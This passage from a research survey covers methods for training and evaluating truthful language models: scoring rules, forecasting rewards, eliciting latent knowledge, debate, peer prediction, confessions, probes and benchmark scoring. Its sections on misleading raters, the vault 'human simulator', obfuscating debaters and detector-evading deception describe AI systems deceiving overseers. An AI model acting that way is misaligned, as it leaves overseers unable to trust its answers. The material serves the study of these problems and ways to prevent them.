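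TruthRL used L = 1, for which the threshold is 50% anyway. Che and colleagues suggest that it also avoided collapse because answering every training question may not have lost points. This fits the results with retrieved documents, where the model trained to answer everything was right more often than wrong. But without documents, such a model was wrong 57.2% of the time on CRAG, and TruthRL's model still attempted 55% of the questions. Collapse is therefore evidently not inevitable even when answering everything loses points.

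Other researchers have met the same problem. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Any reward that ranks abstention above error then favours abstention, and learning stops once every response is an abstention. Its method trains the model first to find out what it can answer, and only then to abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which covers models that search the web, points out that refusing takes much less work than a long search, so it lowers the reward for refusal when the model refuses too often.

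### Scoring stated confidence

A model can instead answer every question and state a probability, so that users can apply their own thresholds. Training then has to reward honest probabilities. Proper scoring rules do this by giving the best average score to a model that states the true probability.

The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The Brier score is the squared error (q − c)², so lower is better. Its average is

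$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p. Squaring the error matters because, with the plain distance between q and c, a model with a 40% chance of being right would do best to state 0%.

However, a model can get a perfect Brier score without being useful. Asked for Edith Marlow's birthday, it could reply "32 July" and state a confidence of 0%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore added a point for a correct answer:

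$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The average reward is

$$p-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is right, p. The expected reward is then p², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, their expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09 when the model states those chances. For an answer with a 40% chance, the expected reward is 0.16 if the model states 40% and −0.20 if it claims certainty.

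Some proper rules cannot replace the Brier score here. The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. An honest answer with a 40% chance of being right would earn 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average, less than the zero for "32 July". The most likely answer would earn more than "32 July" on average only if its chance of being right were above about 65%.

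Damani and colleagues tested their reward by training Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table gives accuracy and calibration error. To calculate calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence, then averaged the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers.

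| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets the error was still large, though less than half of that under the right-or-wrong reward. Prompting the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty reduced its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the new reward. The new method did not make the model fully consistent, since its confidence in incompatible answers to the same question could still add up to more than 100%.

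On HotpotQA, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the key exactly, so p in the derivation is the chance that the grader will accept the answer. If the key contained the misprint of Edith Marlow's birthday, this reward would teach the model to state low confidence in the true date. If a checker rejected a tenth of right answers at random, a model that was certain to be right would do best to state 90%.

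The reward also gives a model little reason to try hard questions, because the best average reward, p², is almost flat near zero. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) saw this effect in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, where they trained a model to answer questions about future events. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. When they added another point for a correct answer, which makes the best average reward p + p², "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

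Che and colleagues likewise recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration and applying the threshold only after training. When they did this with their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions it answered rose from 47% to about 80%. They used a linear probe to read the model's confidence from its internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have stated its confidence accurately in words.

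### Training on forecasts

Forecasting questions have no known answer when the model responds. Developers ask for a probability, wait for the outcome and then score the forecast. To save time, they usually train on past events that happened after the model's training data ends.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and 100,000 that software had generated. The model saw news headlines from before a chosen date and stated a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score. On 1,265 later questions, with seven forecasts per question, its average Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190. OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices did better than any model, at 0.151. Always answering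 50% would score 0.25.

Ordinary GRPO made the forecasts too extreme. With it, 39.3% were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. When the researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the share fell to 7.9%, but some responses now mixed languages or became gibberish.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening and a model's forecasts vary slightly around 10%. Raising a forecast by one percentage point improves the reward by about 0.018 if the event happens, and lowering it by a point improves the reward by about 0.002 if it doesn't. The upward push is nine times as strong but occurs a ninth as often, so the two balance and the forecast stays at 10%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the pushes equally strong, so the more frequent downward push moves the forecast towards zero.

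In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved a more general version of this for questions with several possible outcomes. In their experiments, dividing by the standard deviation worsened the probabilities but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, to search an archive of news and forecast the same event on several dates. The 1,028 training events came from Polymarket. On 230 later events, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. (This version adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2, and spreading the probability evenly would score 0.771.) The model's favoured outcome was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%, but the crowd's forecasts were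 still better.

The researchers tested where the gain came from by giving other models the articles that GLM-4.5-Air had found before and after training. Those models' Brier scores were 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles found after training. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so most of the improvement came from better turning evidence into probabilities.

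Larger models can also improve at forecasting. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post from March 2026 with the forecasting company Mantic, describes training gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward. The model's score on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That put it slightly ahead of the leading general models in the comparison.

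### Leaked answers and doubtful outcomes

Training a model to forecast past events works only if the outcome stays hidden, because otherwise the model can earn the reward by copying it. Ye and colleagues' proof that their reward favours honest forecasts explicitly assumes that the outcome is hidden.

Forecasting questions can themselves leak the answers. Chandak and colleagues had one language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles and another check the questions. Even after this check, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. Training a model on the unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting. After the researchers rewrote or removed the faulty questions, about 52,000 remained. Training on these made an 8-billion-parameter model competitive with much larger ones.

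Search results can also reveal the outcome, because websites update old articles. Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly copies of the news and showed the model nothing from the last month before an event was settled. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that resolved questions may already be in a model's pretraining data and recommends testing on questions that were still open during training.

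A less obvious leak comes from choosing only questions that have already been settled. If a question asks whether something will happen before 2030 and it was settled in 2025, the answer is probably yes. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions originally due to close by the time they collected the data. They also made every test forecast later than the last training outcome. Mantic's training questions ran to December 2025, but its test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025. Some of its model's gain could therefore come from learning about later events in training.

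Waiting for real events removes most of these risks. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks models each evening about events due the next day. The system stores their forecasts, looks up the outcomes the following evening and then updates the models. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

Rewarding a forecast still requires establishing what happened. FutureWorld's software reads the outcome from the website that supplied the question, and drops the question if it cannot find a valid result or match it to the question. Chandak and colleagues rejected 60% of their candidate questions, most often because the article did not clearly support the proposed answer. Such filters avoid many disputes, but they limit training to events with clear outcomes. When the outcome comes from a betting market, a disputed or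 mistaken ruling by the market would affect the reward just as a misprint in an answer key does.

### Whether forecasting requires correspondence

A 70% forecast that a candidate will win an election receives a reward of −0.09 if she wins and −0.49 if she loses, so the same forecast scores differently depending on the result. The model could not have memorised the result, and agreeing with popular opinion helps only if popular opinion is right. Outside mathematics, forecasting is probably the clearest case of a reward that depends on what the world is like.

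Scoring a forecast still falls short of the proof checker's guarantee, because the score depends on a record of the event. A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether 70% was a good estimate. A forecaster who guessed 95% for bad reasons could score better on the election than one who weighed the evidence well and said 70%. The Brier score favours the better forecaster only on average, over many events.

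Measurements can settle predictions as well as news can. Lightning Rod, the company whose software generated most of Turtel and colleagues' training questions, reported in May 2026 that it had trained gpt-oss-120b to predict clinical events from hospital notes. Later entries in each patient's record supplied the outcomes, and calibration error fell by about 70%. A prediction about a laboratory experiment could be scored against an instrument reading, which has the advantage that the experimenter can repeat a doubtful measurement.

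Most questions about the past cannot be turned into forecasts. A developer could ask a model to predict what Edith Marlow's birth certificate will say before an archive releases it, but few facts have such a release date. Training on forecasts may still help with other questions. Chandak and colleagues' model also became better calibrated on SimpleQA, whose questions are about facts that were already settled.

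## When the grader cannot tell a true answer from a convincing one

Graders can eventually check a forecast against what happened. But developers also want models to do work whose results nobody can check reliably, such as judging a plan too complicated for any person to follow. A grader of such work can only reward the answers it finds convincing. If the model has better information than the grader, training may not reward it for passing that information on.

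### The vault and the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to explain the problem. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond, and the owners watch through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the video so far and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video people would rate best.

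Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it on its pedestal. The predicted video looks perfect, but predicting it correctly requires accounting for someone tampering with the camera, so the predictor's calculations must contain information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge.

An obvious way to extract this information is to add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train the reporter on simple scenes, where people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly about complicated ones.

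Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. People are right about the simple scenes, so both reporters give the same answers there. After a well-hidden theft, the translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the simulator would report that it is still there.

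Adding hidden thefts to the training set would not help, because the people labelling them would also say the diamond is there. In the notation of the test for truth-dependence, I(y) is the same whether the diamond is stolen or safe, so "it is there" gets the same score. Labelling mistakes favour the simulator. If people mislabel 1% of the scenes, a perfect translator scores 99% and a perfect simulator scores 100%.

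Better labels do not solve the problem, because a reporter can still match them by imitating a more thorough person. Suppose people can think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and someone stages a theft using one that a typical observer would overlook, then labels the scene correctly. A reporter that imitates the typical observer would get the label wrong, but one that imitates a person who checks all 100 weaknesses would get it right. That reporter would still miss a theft that relied on physics no human understands, and nobody could stage or label such a theft. AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that training a network to predict well could take far fewer resources than explaining to people what it has learned.

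### Penalties for complexity and computing time

Since the reward cannot distinguish the two reporters, developers might add a penalty for complexity, which should favour the translator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only something like a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones.

However, the size of the dictionary depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, finding the diamond is easy. If it represents the room as atoms, or as the fields physicists use to describe them, the dictionary gets longer with each layer between its concepts and ours. The simulator stays the same size, because it needs only the video and a model of a person. If the predictor's concepts were different enough from ours, the simulator would be simpler than the dictionary.

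Christiano and colleagues find penalising computing time more promising. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, whereas the simulator has to reason through each scene as a person would. But if the training scenes are easy to reason about, the simulator's computing time is fixed, while the translator might have to search a predictor with, in their example, ten trillion variables. Harder scenes would help only if they were hard for the simulator but not for the translator, and a scene that depends on an encrypted message would be too hard for both.

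"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for relying on the predictor's later calculations. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, but the simulator must wait for the finished video. In the counterexample, a thief rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody could notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the theft itself is still uncertain. A reporter could therefore rely on earlier calculations by saying "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

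All these counterexamples come from a deliberately strict method that rejects a training strategy if it fails in any conceivable case, so they do not show that training would usually produce a simulator. When the simulator and the translator earn equal rewards, the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns, and that bias could favour the translator. Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

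### An experiment with hurried raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes a model's errors harder for people to see. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, another model wrote a program to solve a problem. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

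People then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, produced before and after training. For the reading task, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes per question. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for most people to read carefully in that time. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. Participants earned more for correct judgments.

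The reading task used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other on the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two models. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

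| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after training, although correctness barely changed. The trained reading model made up evidence that raters found more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers contained fewer contradictions. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled raters far less often, which suggests the flawed reward caused the problem.

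### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The reward models were not given the passage. They scored only a question, two options and an argument, so rewriting the passage to make the other option correct would not have changed the score.

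Chandna and colleagues repeated the run with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the missing-passage flaws and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but not the whole difference from the original result.

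The critique covers only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem statements, but *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, says its authors would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there. In a reply included in the same post, the original team says that common training software also cuts long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to represent people who lack the time to check long sources.

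That defence is reasonable for some kinds of supervision, but it limits what the finding covers. The reading results show what a policy learns when the facts cannot affect its reward, but they give little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF creates that situation. Even the critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and the covariance result for RLHF implies the same wherever convincing errors score well.

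### Debate between models

If a judge cannot find the flaw in an answer, a second model might point it out. In debate, a method Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides which model earns the reward. The true answer scores best if exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one. The facts then affect the reward through objections that an opponent can raise and the judge can follow.

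A dishonest debater can try to make the flaw in its argument impossible to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) considers an argument that splits a claim into many smaller claims. Exactly one of them is false, and neither debater can feasibly work out which. With 100 smaller claims, an honest opponent who had to attack one would have a 1% chance of picking the false one.

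The proposed remedy has the opponent estimate probabilities instead. The opponent could give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true, which implies that on average one is false, without saying which. The first debater then has to dispute one of those estimates. The estimates for the true claims are off by only one percentage point, and the first debater cannot find the false claim either. The guarantee is theoretical, applies to debaters of comparable ability, and requires honest arguments whose conclusions do not depend on such small errors.

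Tests with judges have given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured what judges believed beforehand, so that it would not count prior knowledge as a benefit of debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related subtopics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result gives no statistical support for the paper's claim that the benefit transfers. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

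Those tests measured whether debate helps a judge. Training is a harder test because the debaters adapt to the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate reduced exploitation of the judge, a weaker model that supplied the rewards and did not change during training.

Christiano and colleagues argue that even a debate that worked perfectly would not solve the vault problem. It would make the judge better informed, but a reporter could simulate the better-informed judge and earn full reward while omitting anything that no debate could explain to a person with reasonable effort.

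### Peer prediction

Peer prediction dispenses with a judge of correctness altogether. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the method from economics, where researchers use it to get honest reports from people whose answers nobody can check. Several models answer the same question. A small "expert" model predicts one model's answer, $A_t$, before and after seeing another's, $A_s$, and the model that gave $A_s$ earns

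$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t)$$

An answer therefore scores well if it helps predict the other models' answers. Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, and each model independently believes the right one 80% of the time. Two honest models agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. After the first model says "yes", an expert using this probability raises its prediction that the second will say "yes" from 50% to 68%. The first model scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if the second agrees and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 if it doesn't. Honest answers score 0.07 on average, while reversing every answer scores −0.21. A noncommittal answer leaves the expert's prediction unchanged and scores zero.

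Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no model can do better on average by lying if the others and the expert are honest. Qiu and colleagues note that no other equilibrium gives a higher average reward. The proof assumes that all the models and experts share the same expectations about how answers relate to one another. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version without that assumption, provided the group is large and the experts' expectations are drawn from the same population as the participants'.

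In the main training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used peer prediction to rank answers from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and trained the fine-tuned model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. This restored most of the accuracy it had lost, although the expert model used to score the answers had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

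Peer prediction also became better at telling honest models from deceptive ones as the models grew larger relative to the expert. Direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the expert. A small model that can't solve a problem may still be able to estimate whether one answer makes another more likely.

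These results come from a favourable situation, in which most of the answers were honest and the damaged model had previously known the right ones. Training an ordinary Llama in the same way hardly changed it. The theorems also cover only one model lying alone, not several colluding.

The facts affect this score only through what the other models have learned. If every model had learned Edith Marlow's birthday from the same misprinted obituary, each one's answer would help predict the others' wrong answers, and all would score highly. A model that had found the true date would score highly only if the expert allowed for the fact that someone with the true date can still predict other people's mistake. An expert that simply expected agreement would give the true date a lower score.

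### Confessions

Admitting a fault in an answer normally lowers a model's reward. Developers can avoid this by asking for a separate report, or confession, after the answer and grading the confession only on its honesty, so that an admission does not affect the answer's score. OpenAI researchers described this method in December 2025 and trained a version of GPT-5 with it. The model often confessed to lies and omissions in its answers, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

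Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a confession it judges honest and 0 otherwise, and catches a false denial with probability d. If it recognises every honest admission, admitting a fault earns 1 and denying it earns 1 − d on average, so even a small chance of detection favours the truth. A specific admission is also easier to verify than a hidden fault is to find. At d = 0, admitting and denying earn the same, and a confession that is merely believable scores as well as an honest one.

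The method suits faults that the model has information about, such as a test it skipped or a source it never opened. It cannot correct a false belief, because a model that had learned the misprinted birthday could honestly report no faults.

### Rewards from internal probes

A probe that reads a model's internal state might detect a falsehood that no rater could. Developers could then reward answers that the probe classifies as true or honest. The true answer will score best if the probe responds to the model's information about the world and continues to do so as training changes the model.

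Both conditions are doubtful. A probe trained on statements that people can label is a kind of reporter, so it too could learn to track what people would believe instead of what is true. A linear probe is too small to simulate a person, which seems to favour truth. But a language model trained on human writing already represents what people believe, so the probe could read that off directly. In a small example of this, the film reviews led one unsupervised method to find a character's opinion.

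Wen and colleagues tried using a probe to detect wrong programs from the programming model in their RLHF experiment, but it did little better than guessing. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, on a scale where guessing gets 50%, at detecting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to insert it. This may be because the RLHF model had no internal representation of its programs as wrong. If so, no probe could have found one, and a reward based on a probe would not have corrected the programs.

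Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a lie detector of this kind helps label the training data. Some of the resulting models were honest, while others went on deceiving in ways the detector missed. A more sensitive detector, or a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, made honesty more likely. Filtering text with a probe before training, as in the Mistral biography experiment, puts less pressure on the probe, because the model is not searching for answers that pass the probe.

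### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes to stop rewarding a system for how people receive its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced his alternative, Scientist AI, as a system that has no goals of its own and outputs only probability estimates. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design.

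The Scientist AI design first changes the training data. Ordinary training on an obituary teaches a model to continue "Edith Marlow was born on" with "14 March". Scientist AI's data would instead record that a certain newspaper printed the date, and would reserve plain factual statements for direct measurements, proofs, program results and hypotheses. "Edith Marlow was born on 14 March" would be a hypothesis that might explain what the newspaper printed. Training then moves the system, called the Predictor, toward assigning each hypothesis the probability justified by all the data and the Predictor's prior assumptions.

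Suppose every birthday is equally likely beforehand, newspapers print the right date 95% of the time, and their errors fall evenly on the other dates. The Predictor should then give 14 March a probability of 95%. An independent record with the same date would raise this above 99.99%, but one that gave 2 June would leave the two dates at about 50% each. A website that copied the obituary should barely change the original 95%.

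Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it approximates these probabilities and does not adjust its answers based on the effects they might have. Nothing that happens after an answer is released, including a user's approval, affects the training run. This removes the incentive for sycophancy that preference training can create. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. If the misprinted obituary were its only evidence, it would be 95% sure of the wrong date.

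The Predictor has no truth labels for most hypotheses. Whenever someone has claimed x, it must therefore consider "x is true" as a possible explanation. Bengio and colleagues assume that such explanations will be favoured because one fact can account for many people's statements. This works well when errors are independent. However, small models in Krestnikov's experiments did not favour correct answers over a coherent false rule, which is a reason for caution. If a whole community shares a misconception, "they all learned the same mistake" may explain its statements as well as "they are right" does, and choosing between the two would require another kind of evidence. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption needs empirical testing.

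They also say that the design does not fully solve the problem of latent knowledge. The Predictor has to state the hypotheses behind its more careful answers in ordinary language, and training penalises it if the hypotheses' probabilities are inconsistent. That would expose much of its latent knowledge, but the network could still hold information that it never expresses in words. Their main theorem is that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if such Predictors are rare at every level of training loss and training does not strongly favour them. They do not prove that either condition holds for a real network.

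The paper sets out requirements for the software that converts ordinary text into attributed claims, but gives no algorithm for it. LawZero (2026), the organisation Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. Until such tests produce results, the case for Scientist AI rests on argument, whereas debate, peer prediction and confessions have at least some experimental support.

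## How benchmarks and leaderboards score truth

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, so a method that makes models more truthful is likely to spread only if it raises scores on the benchmarks they watch.

### Selection by score

Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. A developer who ranked them by accuracy would choose o4-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

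Over many such choices, the ranking in effect rewards guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argues that scoring without a penalty for errors encourages models to attempt every question and labs to train them to do so.

### What each kind of grader can miss

Evaluations use several kinds of grader. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks into one score, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists how each of them assigns marks. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which is not part of the Index, ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous replies. A false answer can earn full marks from any of these graders:

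| Grader | Example | How a false answer can earn full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | SimpleQA | The key has the same mistake, or the comparison with it is too lenient |
| Tests | Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks on a computer's command line | No test covers the case in which the work fails |
| Model judge | GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long documents | The judge misses the error, or its marking criteria do not cover it |
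| Human vote | Arena | Voters do not notice the error, or they prefer the answer for other reasons |

Benchmarks with an answer key often still need a grader, because the same answer can take many forms. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Scale AI uses a language model to extract each final answer and compare it with the key. The company acknowledges that another judge might mark borderline cases differently.

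An answer key also gives a lucky guess the same mark as knowledge. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, addressed this by testing models on groups of four closely related, easy questions. The top five models got 96–98% of single attempts right, but on average they got a whole group right only 85.8% of the time. Four independent attempts, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed about 89% of the time, so most of the drop may come from applying a stricter scoring rule to the same small error rate.

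### Benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining

In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Nine gave essentially no credit for admitting ignorance. MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, do not offer "I don't know" as an option. SWE-bench scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a faulty software fix.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores replies to real users' requests out of ten. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply containing made-up facts.

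Some less prominent tests do reward caution. In one, the model reads about two people of different religions fleeing a bombing and has to say who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. HLE's developers publish a calibration error alongside accuracy. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, wrong answers given with 0% confidence get a perfect score on that measure, as "32 July" does on the Brier score. They doubt that more hallucination tests will change much while the main benchmarks continue to reward guessing.

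### Stating the penalty in the question

They propose an open rubric instead, with the scoring rule stated in the question. A benchmark could keep its existing questions and add the penalty for a wrong answer to each one. The model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold set by the penalty.

To test whether this would change which methods developers adopt, the researchers tried a simple way of reducing hallucinations on SimpleQA. A model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The researchers tested four leading models of the time with and without this check, first with no scoring rule in the question and then with one offering half credit for abstaining. The scores below use a penalty of 1 for errors, which creates the same incentive as half credit for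 abstaining.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | With check | Score, rule stated | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score under the stated rule. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

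Most of this reversal comes from the penalty, whether or not the question mentions it. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, the check still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. These figures imply that the check cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of questions. Stating the rule mainly helped the models without the check, because they could then decide when to abstain. GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

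An open rubric can also encourage guessing. When models were told that abstaining earned no credit and were asked for a best guess, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%, so it had scored lower in the original comparison because it was more cautious, not because it knew less.

Kalai and colleagues found that the check helped at every penalty they tried, including zero. At zero, they used a different version in which the model picked the better of its two answers, because abstaining could only have lowered its score. With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

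Kalai and colleagues acknowledge limits to their proposal. Users rarely say how much an error would matter to them, so a benchmark that doesn't state the penalty is closer to ordinary use. It could also test whether a model can judge for itself that a mistake about an elevator's capacity is worse than one about an acronym. Their scoring doesn't account for a reply such as "I would guess 1931", which gives both an answer and a warning. Models may also learn to be careful only when a question mentions a penalty.

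### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, penalizes every wrong answer. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and revised or removed ambiguous ones. For example, the system first asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Because many cases do, it narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

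Models answer without searching the web. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but not how much better. Another language model sorts the answers into four groups. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which the answer key gives as 24.8 million Btu per ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a model that says it is not certain is counted as not attempting the question.

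With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the benchmark's main score is

$$100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

This amounts to a penalty of 1, so guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that refused every question would score zero, which Jackson and colleagues note would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Even the most cautious of those models, however, attempted 42% of the questions.

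They also report a hallucination rate:

$$\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

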